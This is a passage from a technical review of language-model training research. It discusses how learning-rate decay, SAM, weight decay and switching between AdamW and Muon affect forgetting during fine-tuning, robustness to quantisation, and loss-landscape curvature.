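| Average | 54.1 | 54.4 | 53.9 | 55.0 |

Leaving out decay gave the largest gain on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and slightly worse results on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. The smaller model's average gain of 0.3 points is weak evidence by itself, because it is well within the 1-point spread among the decaying schedules. The larger model's gain of 1.1 points exceeds the 0.8-point spread among its decaying schedules.

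Yano and colleagues found the same reversal in longer and more realistic runs. With 2 trillion tokens, leaving out decay improved the smaller model by 0.7 points. They also added mid-training, a stage of training on selected, high-quality data before fine-tuning. Keeping the learning rate constant through both pre-training and mid-training improved the smaller model by 0.8 points and the larger one by 1.1.

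These averages can depend heavily on one test. Two of the larger models had the same constant-rate pretraining and selected fine-tuning rate, and differed only in whether the learning rate fell during mid-training. After fine-tuning, the model without decay scored 2.5 points higher on average over seven tests. That lead came entirely from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, on which it scored 54.7 and the model with decay scored 34.5. On the other six tests, the model without decay was about 0.5 points worse on average. Decay clearly harmed the model's maths here, but the result does not show a general loss of ability.

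The higher base loss without learning-rate decay may also be partly temporary. At a constant learning rate, the weights keep oscillating across the valley in the loss. Yano and colleagues decayed the learning rate to zero at the end of fine-tuning, which may have reduced this oscillation. That would help explain why the worse base models caught up after fine-tuning, though not why they overtook the others.

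Yano and colleagues attribute the advantage to lower curvature. Among the smaller models, those trained with decay had a Hessian trace two to three times as high as the one trained without it. Across the seven schedules for that size, the trace correlated at −0.71 with the average score after fine-tuning. This falls just short of the magnitude usually required for statistical significance with seven points (0.75). The model without decay also lies at the favourable end of both measures, so it strongly affects the correlation.

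### SAM in the decay phase

A developer can also keep the decay and use SAM to limit the rise in curvature. Watts and colleagues first tested SAM throughout pretraining, in models with 20 to 150 million weights. They fine-tuned each model at many learning rates and compared forgetting at equal fine-tuning loss, because a model can avoid forgetting by learning less. In models with 60 million weights pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on computer code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.1 after SAM and 0.5 after AdamW.

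SAM often gave a slightly worse base model, so it might reduce forgetting only because it trains more slowly and thus avoids overtraining. To test this, Watts and colleagues also compared checkpoints with equal pretraining loss, and SAM still led to less forgetting.

In the next experiment, a 60-million-weight model was trained with AdamW and switched to SAM only for the decay phase, the last 10% of the run. At the same fine-tuning loss on code, this model forgot less than one trained with AdamW throughout. The late switch kept much of the benefit of using SAM for the whole run. It added about 10% to the training compute, while using SAM throughout roughly doubles it.

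The same experiment was then run on OLMo-2-1B, starting from a checkpoint already trained on 4 trillion tokens. Two copies were trained on another 50 billion tokens while the learning rate fell, one with AdamW and one with SAM. Before fine-tuning, their average scores on ten benchmarks were close, at 43.2 for AdamW and 42.9 for SAM. The table shows how much less the SAM model forgot after fine-tuning on four datasets.

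| Fine-tuning data | Reduction in forgetting with SAM |
|---|---|
| MetaMath (maths) | 31% |
| StackMathQA (maths) | 22% |
| Tülu 3 (instructions) | 35% |
| MusicPile (music) | no gain |

Watts and colleagues measured how far both models' scores fell from the AdamW model's starting score of 43.2, which slightly favours AdamW. They again chose fine-tuning settings that gave the two models equal fine-tuning loss.

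This is strong evidence that the optimiser used at the end of pretraining can affect a model's later behaviour. The two copies shared everything up to the switch, and the different optimisers ran for only about 1% of the total tokens. The experiment resembles Zhou and colleagues' late switches to SAM in image classifiers, except that here the benefit appeared only after the weights were changed. But it used one model and one random seed, and the result on MusicPile shows that the benefit depends on the new data.

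### Shorter decays and higher peak rates

The learning rate alone can produce a similar trade-off. Watts and colleagues varied the length of the learning-rate decay in a 60-million-weight model trained on 192 billion tokens. A decay over the last 20% of the run gave the lowest pretraining loss, but a decay over the last 5%, the shortest they tried, gave the best balance between learning code and forgetting. Choosing the decay length by pretraining loss alone would therefore produce a model that forgets more.

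Higher peak learning rates also consistently gave a better balance between learning and forgetting, even when they made the base model worse. Unlike a shorter decay, a higher peak affects the whole run, not just the end, so this result makes it harder to credit the late phase alone.

### Testing the quadratic formula

Lower curvature is a plausible explanation for these results, but fine-tuning could move the weights too far for the quadratic approximation to hold. Watts and colleagues checked whether it held in the 60-million-weight models fine-tuned on code. For each run, they computed ½ΔᵀHΔ from the actual weight change Δ and compared the predicted pretraining loss with the measured loss.

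The formula usually overestimated the loss. It was accurate after short pretraining runs and at low fine-tuning learning rates, but became less accurate with longer pretraining or higher rates. It was also more accurate for models trained with SAM than with AdamW. The overestimates suggest that the curvature of the loss decreases further from the pretrained weights. A similar sub-quadratic shape may keep SAM from leaving its valley when it is used late in image training.

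The formula is therefore most useful as a rough upper limit on forgetting. Lowering the limit does not guarantee less forgetting, but SAM lowered both the limit and forgetting in these models. SAM and a higher peak learning rate each reduced the curvature κ along the path that fine-tuning took. This is better evidence than a lower trace or largest eigenvalue would be, since those may describe directions that fine-tuning hardly uses. However, fine-tuning takes a different path from each base model, so κ depends on both the base model and its fine-tuning.

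### Quantisation

Quantisation changes the weights without any new data, so it tests robustness more directly. Storing a weight in 4 bits leaves 16 possible values. If these are a distance s apart and each weight goes to the nearest one, the rounding errors have a variance of about s²/12. If the errors are also independent, the quadratic formula gives an average rise in loss of

s²tr(H)/24.

With 3 bits there are 8 values, so over the same range the gaps are about 2.1 times as wide as with 4 bits, and the predicted damage is about 4.6 times as large. Practical methods do better than simple rounding. GPTQ, the method Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues mainly used, chooses the rounded weights so that each layer's outputs change as little as possible on sample data. The formula is therefore only a guide for these methods, but it explains why the trace might matter.

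One study measured quantisation error, as the relative rise in loss, in hundreds of released checkpoints from six families of models with up to 32 billion weights. In SmolLM3, the 4-bit error rose early in training, stayed fairly constant for about 10 trillion tokens, and then rose sharply when the learning rate fell. In the OLMo 2 models, the 3-bit error grew gradually during a slow cosine decay and much faster during the steep linear decay that followed.

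Kumar and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues had earlier concluded that training on more data makes models harder to quantise. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues argue that the learning-rate schedule confounded those results. In their 160-million-weight model, quantisation error ended up similar whether the learning-rate decay started at 12 billion tokens, 82 billion, or points in between. When they repeated Kumar and colleagues' analysis with a cosine schedule, the error grew with the amount of training text, as before. With a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the error did not grow in the 160-million-weight model and grew more slowly in a 70-million-weight model.

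The amount of text may still matter in longer runs. In Watts and colleagues' 60-million-weight models, quantisation did much more damage after 192 billion tokens than after 12 billion. Their longest run used 3,200 tokens per weight, compared with about 625 for the 160-million-weight model at 100 billion tokens. But Watts and colleagues also used a lower peak learning rate for longer runs, 0.0003 for the longest and 0.001 for the shortest, so their experiment does not separate the effect of the amount of text from that of the learning rate either.

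Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' learning-rate comparison fits the curvature account especially well. Quantisation moved the weights less in models trained at a lower peak rate, yet it raised their loss more. By the quadratic formula, the curvature along the direction of the rounding errors must therefore have been higher in those models. Factors other than the final rate also matter. In one comparison, a cosine schedule with a much higher peak gave lower quantisation error and validation loss than a warmup-stable-decay schedule.

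Weight averaging can give some of the benefits of decay without the loss of robustness. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained the 160-million-weight model at a constant rate and averaged recent checkpoints. The averaged model was slightly worse than a model with decay at full precision, but after 3-bit quantisation it had a lower loss than all the models with decay. The averaged weights also lay in a flatter region. Decay and averaging can therefore reach almost the same loss at points with quite different curvature, which the simple picture of decay as noise removal does not explain.

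The choice of optimiser in the decay phase also affects how much quantisation lowers a model's scores. After 4-bit quantisation, the average score of the OLMo-2-1B model that finished with AdamW fell from 43.2 to 38.9. The model that finished with SAM scored 40.6, a 40% smaller drop when measured from the same starting score. Most of the difference came from GSM8K, a test that requires several correct steps in a row. On it, the AdamW model fell from 44.0 to 21.6 and the SAM model from 42.5 to 35.2. Without GSM8K, the SAM model's average drop would be only about 17% smaller.

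Later stages of training can also change a model's robustness to quantisation. In SmolLM3, training on longer texts reduced the damage from 3-bit quantisation, mid-training on reasoning increased it, and instruction tuning and preference training then reduced it again. The model that developers eventually quantise may therefore be more or less robust than the base model was at the end of pretraining.

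### Weight decay and learning new tasks

A model that forgets little may still learn new tasks poorly. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) studied the ability to learn, which they call plasticity, in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. They pretrained models with different weight decay strengths, fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, and measured their performance on those tasks. The table shows which of the strengths they tried gave the lowest pretraining loss and which gave the best average performance on six reasoning tasks. A common default is 0.1.

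| Model | Tokens per weight | Best for pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, the best model after fine-tuning came from a stronger weight decay than the one that gave the lowest pretraining loss. The exception was the largest model. Yano and colleagues found the same kind of reversal with a different setting.

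Han and colleagues found that stronger weight decay made the model's internal representations easier to separate with a linear classifier, constrained its attention matrices (which control how it combines information from different tokens) and reduced overfitting. Any of these could help a model learn. They do not use sharpness to explain weight decay's effect on plasticity. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that stronger weight decay also reduced quantisation error at similar pretraining loss, though it had a smaller effect than the learning rate. Weight decay may therefore improve robustness and plasticity in different ways. Both studies applied it throughout pretraining, so they do not show when it is needed.

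### Lower fine-tuning rates

Developers who want to limit forgetting could fine-tune at a lower learning rate. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about one billion weights at different learning rates and found that, at equal fine-tuning training loss, the models trained at higher rates forgot more. In the OLMo models, doubling the size of a step roughly doubled the change in the internal representations but less than doubled the reduction in fine-tuning loss, so larger steps changed the representations more for the same reduction in loss.

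Fine-tuning later, sharper checkpoints had much the same effect as fine-tuning earlier ones at a higher learning rate. An experiment that uses a single fine-tuning rate could therefore exaggerate the harm of late training, because that rate may suit the flatter model but be too high for the sharper one.

Tuning the learning rate does not always remove the problem. Springer and colleagues also tuned it separately for each of their small models, choosing the rate that gave the best result on the new task. On four of the six datasets, the pretraining loss after fine-tuning still eventually got worse with longer pretraining. On two, the result on the new task also eventually got worse. Lower rates could delay the damage, but the models then learned the new task less well. Watts and colleagues also compared models at equal fine-tuning loss across a wide range of rates, so SAM's advantage there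 is not just the result of one badly chosen rate.

In Yano and colleagues' main experiment, the selected learning rate was three times as high for the 1-billion-weight model without decay as for the models with decay. A flatter model may tolerate larger steps, which could be part of its advantage. Because the learning rates differed, the experiment compares complete recipes and cannot show how much of the gain comes directly from lower curvature.

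### Model size and the amount of text

It is uncertain how much of this applies to the largest models. OLMo-1B showed overtraining beyond 2.5 trillion tokens, or about 2,500 tokens per weight. The 7-billion-weight models that did not show it were trained on at most about 430 tokens per weight. If this ratio determines when overtraining begins, a model of that size would need more than 17 trillion tokens to reach the same point. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with about twenty tokens per weight, would be far below that ratio. Overtraining may then be mainly a problem for small models that developers train on very large amounts of text to make them cheap to run.

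The effects of the learning rate appear at lower ratios of training tokens to weights. Leaving out decay gave Yano and colleagues' 8-billion-weight model an advantage of 1.1 points after training on only about 60 tokens per weight. Quantisation error also rose during decay in OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion weights. No comparable experiment has tested SAM in the decay phase of a model larger than OLMo-2-1B.

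## Switching between AdamW and Muon in language models

Muon often lowers a language model's loss faster than AdamW, but a developer can switch to AdamW before pretraining ends, and can fine-tune with either optimiser. The last optimiser could matter by making more progress in the remaining steps or by leading the weights to a different kind of solution. Only the second effect is an implicit bias. Here, "late phase" means the last part of pretraining, when the learning rate usually falls, and excludes the fine-tuning that follows.

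### Why Muon can overshoot

Muon fixes the singular values of its update, so its steps do not shrink as the gradient shrinks. For a single weight, it reduces to sign descent, and every step has length η, the learning rate.

On the loss ½x² with learning rate η = 0.1, gradient descent moves from x = 0.05 to 0.045 and keeps getting closer to the minimum. A sign step moves from 0.05 to −0.05, where the loss is the same, and the weight then jumps back and forth between these two points unless η falls. The fixed step is an advantage further from the minimum, where sign steps get from x = 1.05 to 0.05 in 10 steps and gradient descent needs 29.

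Momentum can make the overshoot worse. From x = 0.07, the first sign step lands at −0.03, closer to the minimum. If the momentum still points the same way, the second step lands at −0.13, further from the minimum than the starting point. Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer*, prove a version of this for matrices. At a small distance *a* from a minimum, Muon's largest safe learning rate is proportional to *a*, while gradient descent's does not depend on *a*. The proof assumes that the weights differ from the minimum mainly in their singular values, and that the momentum points along the same directions.

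Their main model is a task in which the optimiser must recover a matrix from linear measurements of it. They reduce the training to three numbers: a signal, which should reach 1, and two nuisance components, which should reach 0. In the terms of the river-valley account, the signal measures progress along the river and the other two measure height up the walls. In the simplest case, with infinitesimal steps, a nuisance component β follows

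gradient descent: β(t) = β₀ / (1 + 4κβ₀t),

Muon: β(t) = (√β₀ − t)² until it reaches zero,

where κ measures the curvature. Muon arrives in a finite time, and gradient descent only gets closer.

With a finite step size η, Muon needs on the order of 1/η steps along the river to come within a distance of order η of the target. The bound for gradient descent is (1/η) log(1/η). At η = 0.01 the extra factor is about 4.6, so this theorem gives Muon only a modest speed advantage. Gradient descent can then refine the solution to any accuracy, while Muon at a fixed learning rate overshoots.

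The theory explains Muon's contrast with gradient descent better than its contrast with AdamW. Without memory of earlier gradients, Adam would take sign steps too. Shen and colleagues prove that Adam's safe learning rate need not shrink near the solution, and Adam's memory of earlier, larger gradients can shorten its steps as the gradients fall. But AdamW runs also gain a lot from learning-rate decay, so Muon and AdamW probably differ only in degree.

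A falling learning rate does not rescue Muon on every function. *Muon Does Not Converge on Convex Lipschitz Functions* (2026) shows that it can fail on some convex functions whatever the schedule. A small example suggests how. Let

f(x, y) = 2|x − y| + |x + y|,

which has its minimum at (0, 0). At (2, 1) the gradient is (3, −1), so a sign step lowers x and raises y by the same amount. Once y exceeds x, the gradient is (−1, 3) and the step does the reverse. The sum x + y stays at 3, so f never falls below 3, unless the weights land exactly on the crease x = y. Muon without momentum takes these steps when x and y are the diagonal entries of a weight matrix. Momentum would average the two gradients and might escape, so the example is a warning about worst cases and not a forecast for language models.

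### Finishing pretraining with AdamW

Shen and colleagues tested switching from Muon to AdamW late in training, on a language model with 250 million weights and a subset of web text with about 250 million tokens. In the first set of runs, which lasted 15,000 steps, neither optimiser's learning rate decayed. One run kept Muon throughout, with a learning rate of 0.005. The others switched to AdamW, with a learning rate of 0.00005, between steps 10,000 and 14,000. Every run that switched did better than the one that kept Muon.

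The switch from Muon to AdamW also made the steps smaller, so this does not isolate the effect of the optimiser. A 1,000 × 1,000 orthogonal matrix has entries of about 0.03, so Muon with a learning rate of 0.005 changes each weight in a matrix of that size by about 0.00016 per step. AdamW typically changes a weight by about 0.2 times its learning rate, which is 0.00001 here. The steps therefore became roughly 15 times smaller, and lowering Muon's learning rate might have helped just as much.

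The second set of runs, which lasted 20,000 steps, is a fairer test. The Muon runs included linear and cosine decay. Switching to AdamW at step 17,000 or 18,000, with its own decay, gave a lower validation loss than any of the Muon schedules, but the differences in training loss were small. Overshooting is a failure to lower the training loss, so it does not directly explain a gain that appears mainly on new text.

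Several other things changed at the switch. AdamW ran without weight decay, while the default elsewhere was 0.1, and it started from averages estimated on 1,024 extra batches. The results show the best AdamW schedule for each switching time, and most settings were run with one seed. The most useful missing control is a Muon run that keeps its high learning rate until step 17,000 or 18,000 and then decays it.

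Shen and colleagues call the method insensitive to the exact switching step, but they also report clear differences between steps. Without decay, later switches generally did better, up to the latest one at 93% of the run. With decay, switches at 85% and 90% ended with markedly lower loss than those at 75% and 80%, while a switch at 95% left AdamW too little time to match the best. These results fit the claim only if "insensitive" means that a wide range of switching times beats Muon alone. A developer who wants the lowest loss still has to choose the time with some care.

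The river-valley account also predicts that an ordinary learning-rate cut works best late in training, so the preference for a late switch does not show that AdamW itself is needed.

### Fine-tuning with the other optimiser

In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) pretrained two language models with 561 million weights, one with each optimiser, and tuned them to reach similar benchmark scores. They then fine-tuned both on Wikipedia text with each optimiser, at a range of learning rates. The table gives the best perplexity as a fraction of its value before fine-tuning, so lower is better.

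| | Pretrained with Adam | Pretrained with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with Adam | 0.710 | 0.739 |
| Fine-tuned with Muon | 0.719 | 0.716 |

Changing optimiser raised perplexity by about 1% for the Adam-pretrained model and 3% for the Muon-pretrained one. The best learning rate was also lower after a change, which suggests that the mismatched updates did more damage to what the model had learned in pretraining.

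Qu and colleagues attribute this to implicit bias. The two optimisers reach different solutions in a simple regression, just as they favour different margins in classifiers. Suppose a model has two weights, starts from zero and must output 1 for the input (2, 1). Sign descent, their stand-in for Adam, ends at (1/3, 1/3), the fit with the smallest maximum entry. Muon ends at (0.4, 0.2), the fit with the smallest spectral norm. Both fit the training example exactly, but for the new input (1, −1) the first predicts 0 and the second predicts 0.2. The proof requires step sizes that shrink to zero.

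Llama 2-7B was pretrained with Adam. After fine-tuning on maths, it scored 61.7% on the GSM8K maths problems with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. Its average on commonsense tests fell from 63.5 to 56.8 with Adam and to 55.4 with Muon, so the model learned less and forgot more with Muon. With LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank correction to them, the maths scores were almost equal, at 59.6%. Muon scored lower again when the correction had a high rank, which fits the idea that restricting the updates reduces the damage.

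The Llama comparison includes no model pretrained with Muon, so Muon might simply be worse at fine-tuning for maths. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, found some evidence for this. They pretrained GPT-2 models with each optimiser and fine-tuned them with both. At a given level of performance on the new task, models always forgot less when fine-tuned with the optimiser used to pretrain them. But the model trained with Muon throughout did slightly worse on maths than the one trained with AdamW throughout, even though it started fine-tuning with a much lower loss on the maths data (3.20 against 3.51).

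Liu and colleagues explain the benefit of matching the fine-tuning optimiser to the pretraining optimiser by applying the curvature account of forgetting to each layer. If fine-tuning changes a weight matrix by ΔW, pretraining loss rises roughly in proportion to the average of ‖ΔWx‖², where x is the layer's input on pretraining text. Pretraining with AdamW leaves these inputs sparser than pretraining with Muon does. Under strong assumptions about the shape of the inputs, fine-tuning with an optimiser from the same family as the pretraining optimiser keeps forgetting within a constant factor of the minimum possible.

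They suggest that Muon is weak in maths because it memorises too readily. They trained models on a mixture of ordinary text and shuffled text, which can be predicted only from memory. Muon predicted 65.0% of the next tokens in the shuffled text and AdamW 55.8%. Muon also had a lower training loss (1.14 against 1.44), so part of the difference may come from faster training, but that does not explain why Muon was slightly less accurate on the ordinary text (88.9% against 90.1%).

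### A grid of mixed optimisers

Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026) tested mismatch more systematically in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*. Their mixed optimiser takes a Muon step with probability p and an AdamW step otherwise, and scales both kinds of step to a similar size. They pretrained models with 1.2 billion weights on 24 billion tokens at seven values of p from 0 to 1. They then fine-tuned each model on the Tülu 3 instruction data at each of the same seven values, with three seeds for each of the 49 combinations.

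They split the average score on six maths, coding and general benchmarks into

overall mean + pretraining effect + fine-tuning effect + interaction.

If matching the optimisers helps, the interaction should be positive where p is the same in both stages. In those cells it ranged from −0.6 to +0.3 points, and was −0.2 for AdamW followed by AdamW and +0.2 for Muon followed by Muon. The fine-tuning optimiser's own effect was larger, rising from −0.9 points for pure AdamW to +0.7 for pure Muon. Muon was therefore the better choice for fine-tuning in these runs, whichever optimiser came first.

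Using the same optimiser for pretraining and fine-tuning did affect forgetting. Fine-tuning the AdamW-pretrained model raised its pretraining loss by 0.49 with AdamW and 0.73 with Muon. For the Muon-pretrained model, the loss rose by 0.36 with AdamW and 0.38 with Muon. Muon therefore caused much more forgetting than AdamW after AdamW pretraining, but only slightly more after Muon pretraining. All runs used the same learning rate and, unlike in Liu and colleagues' experiments, were not compared at equal fine-tuning loss, so the models may have learned different amounts.

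### Longer pretraining

Zhao and colleagues also pretrained a pure AdamW model and a pure Muon model on 193 billion tokens. The table gives average benchmark scores after fine-tuning.

| Pretraining | Fine-tuned with AdamW | Fine-tuned with Muon | Gain from Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 24 billion tokens | 15.8 | 17.2 | 1.4 |
| Muon, 24 billion tokens | 17.0 | 18.8 | 1.8 |
| AdamW, 193 billion tokens | 22.0 | 21.9 | −0.1 |
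| Muon, 193 billion tokens | 24.7 | 27.6 | 2.9 |

The interaction is measured by the difference between the two gains, which is 1.8 − 1.4 = 0.4 points after short pretraining and 2.9 − (−0.1) = 3.0 points after long pretraining. Splitting the 3.0 points over the four cells, as in the grid, gives ±0.75 per cell. The fine-tuning optimiser's own effect in the same cells is ±0.7, so after long pretraining the interaction matters about as much as the choice of fine-tuning optimiser.

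The interaction is positive on all six benchmarks and far larger than the variation between seeds would explain. But the seeds varied only the fine-tuning, so a peculiarity of one pretraining run could have contributed to the interaction.

The conclusion that developers can choose the pretraining and fine-tuning optimisers largely independently holds for the AdamW-pretrained model, which scored the same with both fine-tuning optimisers. It fits poorly with the result for the Muon-pretrained model, where changing to AdamW for fine-tuning lowered the score by 2.9 points. The second result matters for the large models that developers already pretrain with Muon.

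*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) is further evidence that the amount of pretraining matters. In models with 30 to 600 million weights, trained on between 5 and 2,560 tokens per weight, the fine-tuning gap between Muon and AdamW reversed as pretraining data increased. Zhao and colleagues' two budgets, about 20 and 160 tokens per weight, may therefore not be typical of models that developers train for much longer.

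Results on released models are mixed. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned six Llama and Qwen models on Tülu 3, and Muon had the higher average score in five, although the differences for Qwen were small. On Llama 2-7B, Muon scored 52.3% on GSM8K and AdamW 50.4%, whereas Qu and colleagues found that AdamW scored higher with the same base model and test. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned on maths alone, which may be why the mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning optimisers did more harm in their experiment.

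The choice of optimiser mattered less in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on rewards for correct answers to maths problems. Muon and AdamW reached similar scores with little forgetting, even though they changed the weights very differently. The stable rank of the change, which roughly counts the directions it is spread across, was 359 to 656 with Muon and 5 to 19 with AdamW.

### Faster convergence or a different solution

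Much of Muon's advantage is a lower loss. After 193 billion tokens, Zhao and colleagues' Muon model had a validation loss of 2.74, compared with 2.80 for their AdamW model. This lower loss could explain a better score after fine-tuning, even if both optimisers reached the same kind of solution.

In another experiment, they continued pretraining the shorter-run models on the original data, with a tuned learning rate for each combination. The last optimiser made little difference to the loss.

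| | Continued with AdamW | Continued with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained with AdamW | 2.6592 | 2.6580 |
| Pretrained with Muon | 2.6114 | 2.6099 |

The choice of last optimiser changed the loss by 0.0012 to 0.0015, while the choice of first optimiser changed it by about 0.048. Finishing with Muon gave a slightly lower loss in both rows. This shows that Muon can refine a model when its learning rate is low enough. It does not contradict the overshoot theory, because the learning rates were at least 20 times lower than the pretraining peak.

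The weights give clearer evidence that the two optimisers reach different solutions. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a GPT-2 model with about 50 million weights to a loss of 3.51 with AdamW and another to 3.48 with Muon. In the layer they examined, the stable rank of the weight matrix was 61 with AdamW and 140 with Muon. Such a large gap at nearly the same loss is hard to explain by training speed alone.

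They then tested whether a path of low loss joins the two kinds of solution. To line up the models, they reordered the neurons and rotated the internal representations of one of them, which leaves its predictions unchanged. Even between two models from the same optimiser, a straight line then had a loss barrier of 0.18 to 0.45, which a path with one trained bend reduced to between 0.01 and 0.06. Along a path from the AdamW model to the Muon model, the loss also stayed at or below 3.55, while the stable rank rose steadily. The models therefore belong to a connected region of low loss, although this does not put them in one valley by the straight-line definition.

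Zhang and colleagues study the zero-loss solutions of two-layer ReLU networks that satisfy each optimiser's norm limit. The limit is on the largest entry for AdamW and on the spectral norm for Muon. In a wide enough network, each optimiser's solutions form a connected set, and the two sets may or may not overlap. For a network with two neurons, they construct data for which the two sets lie on separate pieces of the full zero-loss set, like the two branches of uv = 1, so the loss reaches at least ½ somewhere on every path between them.

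A late switch of optimiser might not follow a low-loss path even if one exists. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm trains the bend specifically to keep the loss low, whereas an optimiser follows its own gradients. Shen and colleagues report losses but not the singular values of the weights, so it is unknown whether a late AdamW phase removes Muon's high stable rank.

### Choosing an optimiser for its solutions

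Pascanu and colleagues argue in their 2025 position paper that developers should use such differences deliberately. They distinguish the functions a network can represent from those that training can reach, which depend partly on the optimiser. In one of their examples, the optimiser multiplies each weight's step by |θ|^β, where θ is the weight and β is above zero. At β = 1, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundredth as far as a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Small weights therefore tend to stay small, and developers can later remove many of them. This makes the solution sparser, though training may be slower.

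In another example, a small network learned pairs of handwritten digits in sequence. With Adam it was accurate only on the last pair, and a lower learning rate did not help. With Shampoo it kept some of its accuracy on earlier pairs.

Pascanu and colleagues accept that changing the architecture could often have the same effect as changing the optimiser. They reply that a developer who fine-tunes a large pretrained model can no longer change its architecture but can still choose the optimiser. Zhao and colleagues found in their longer runs that this choice changed the scores of one Muon-pretrained model by 2.9 points. They did not compare the fine-tuned models at equal fine-tuning loss, so it is unclear whether Muon found a different kind of solution or just fitted the instruction data better.
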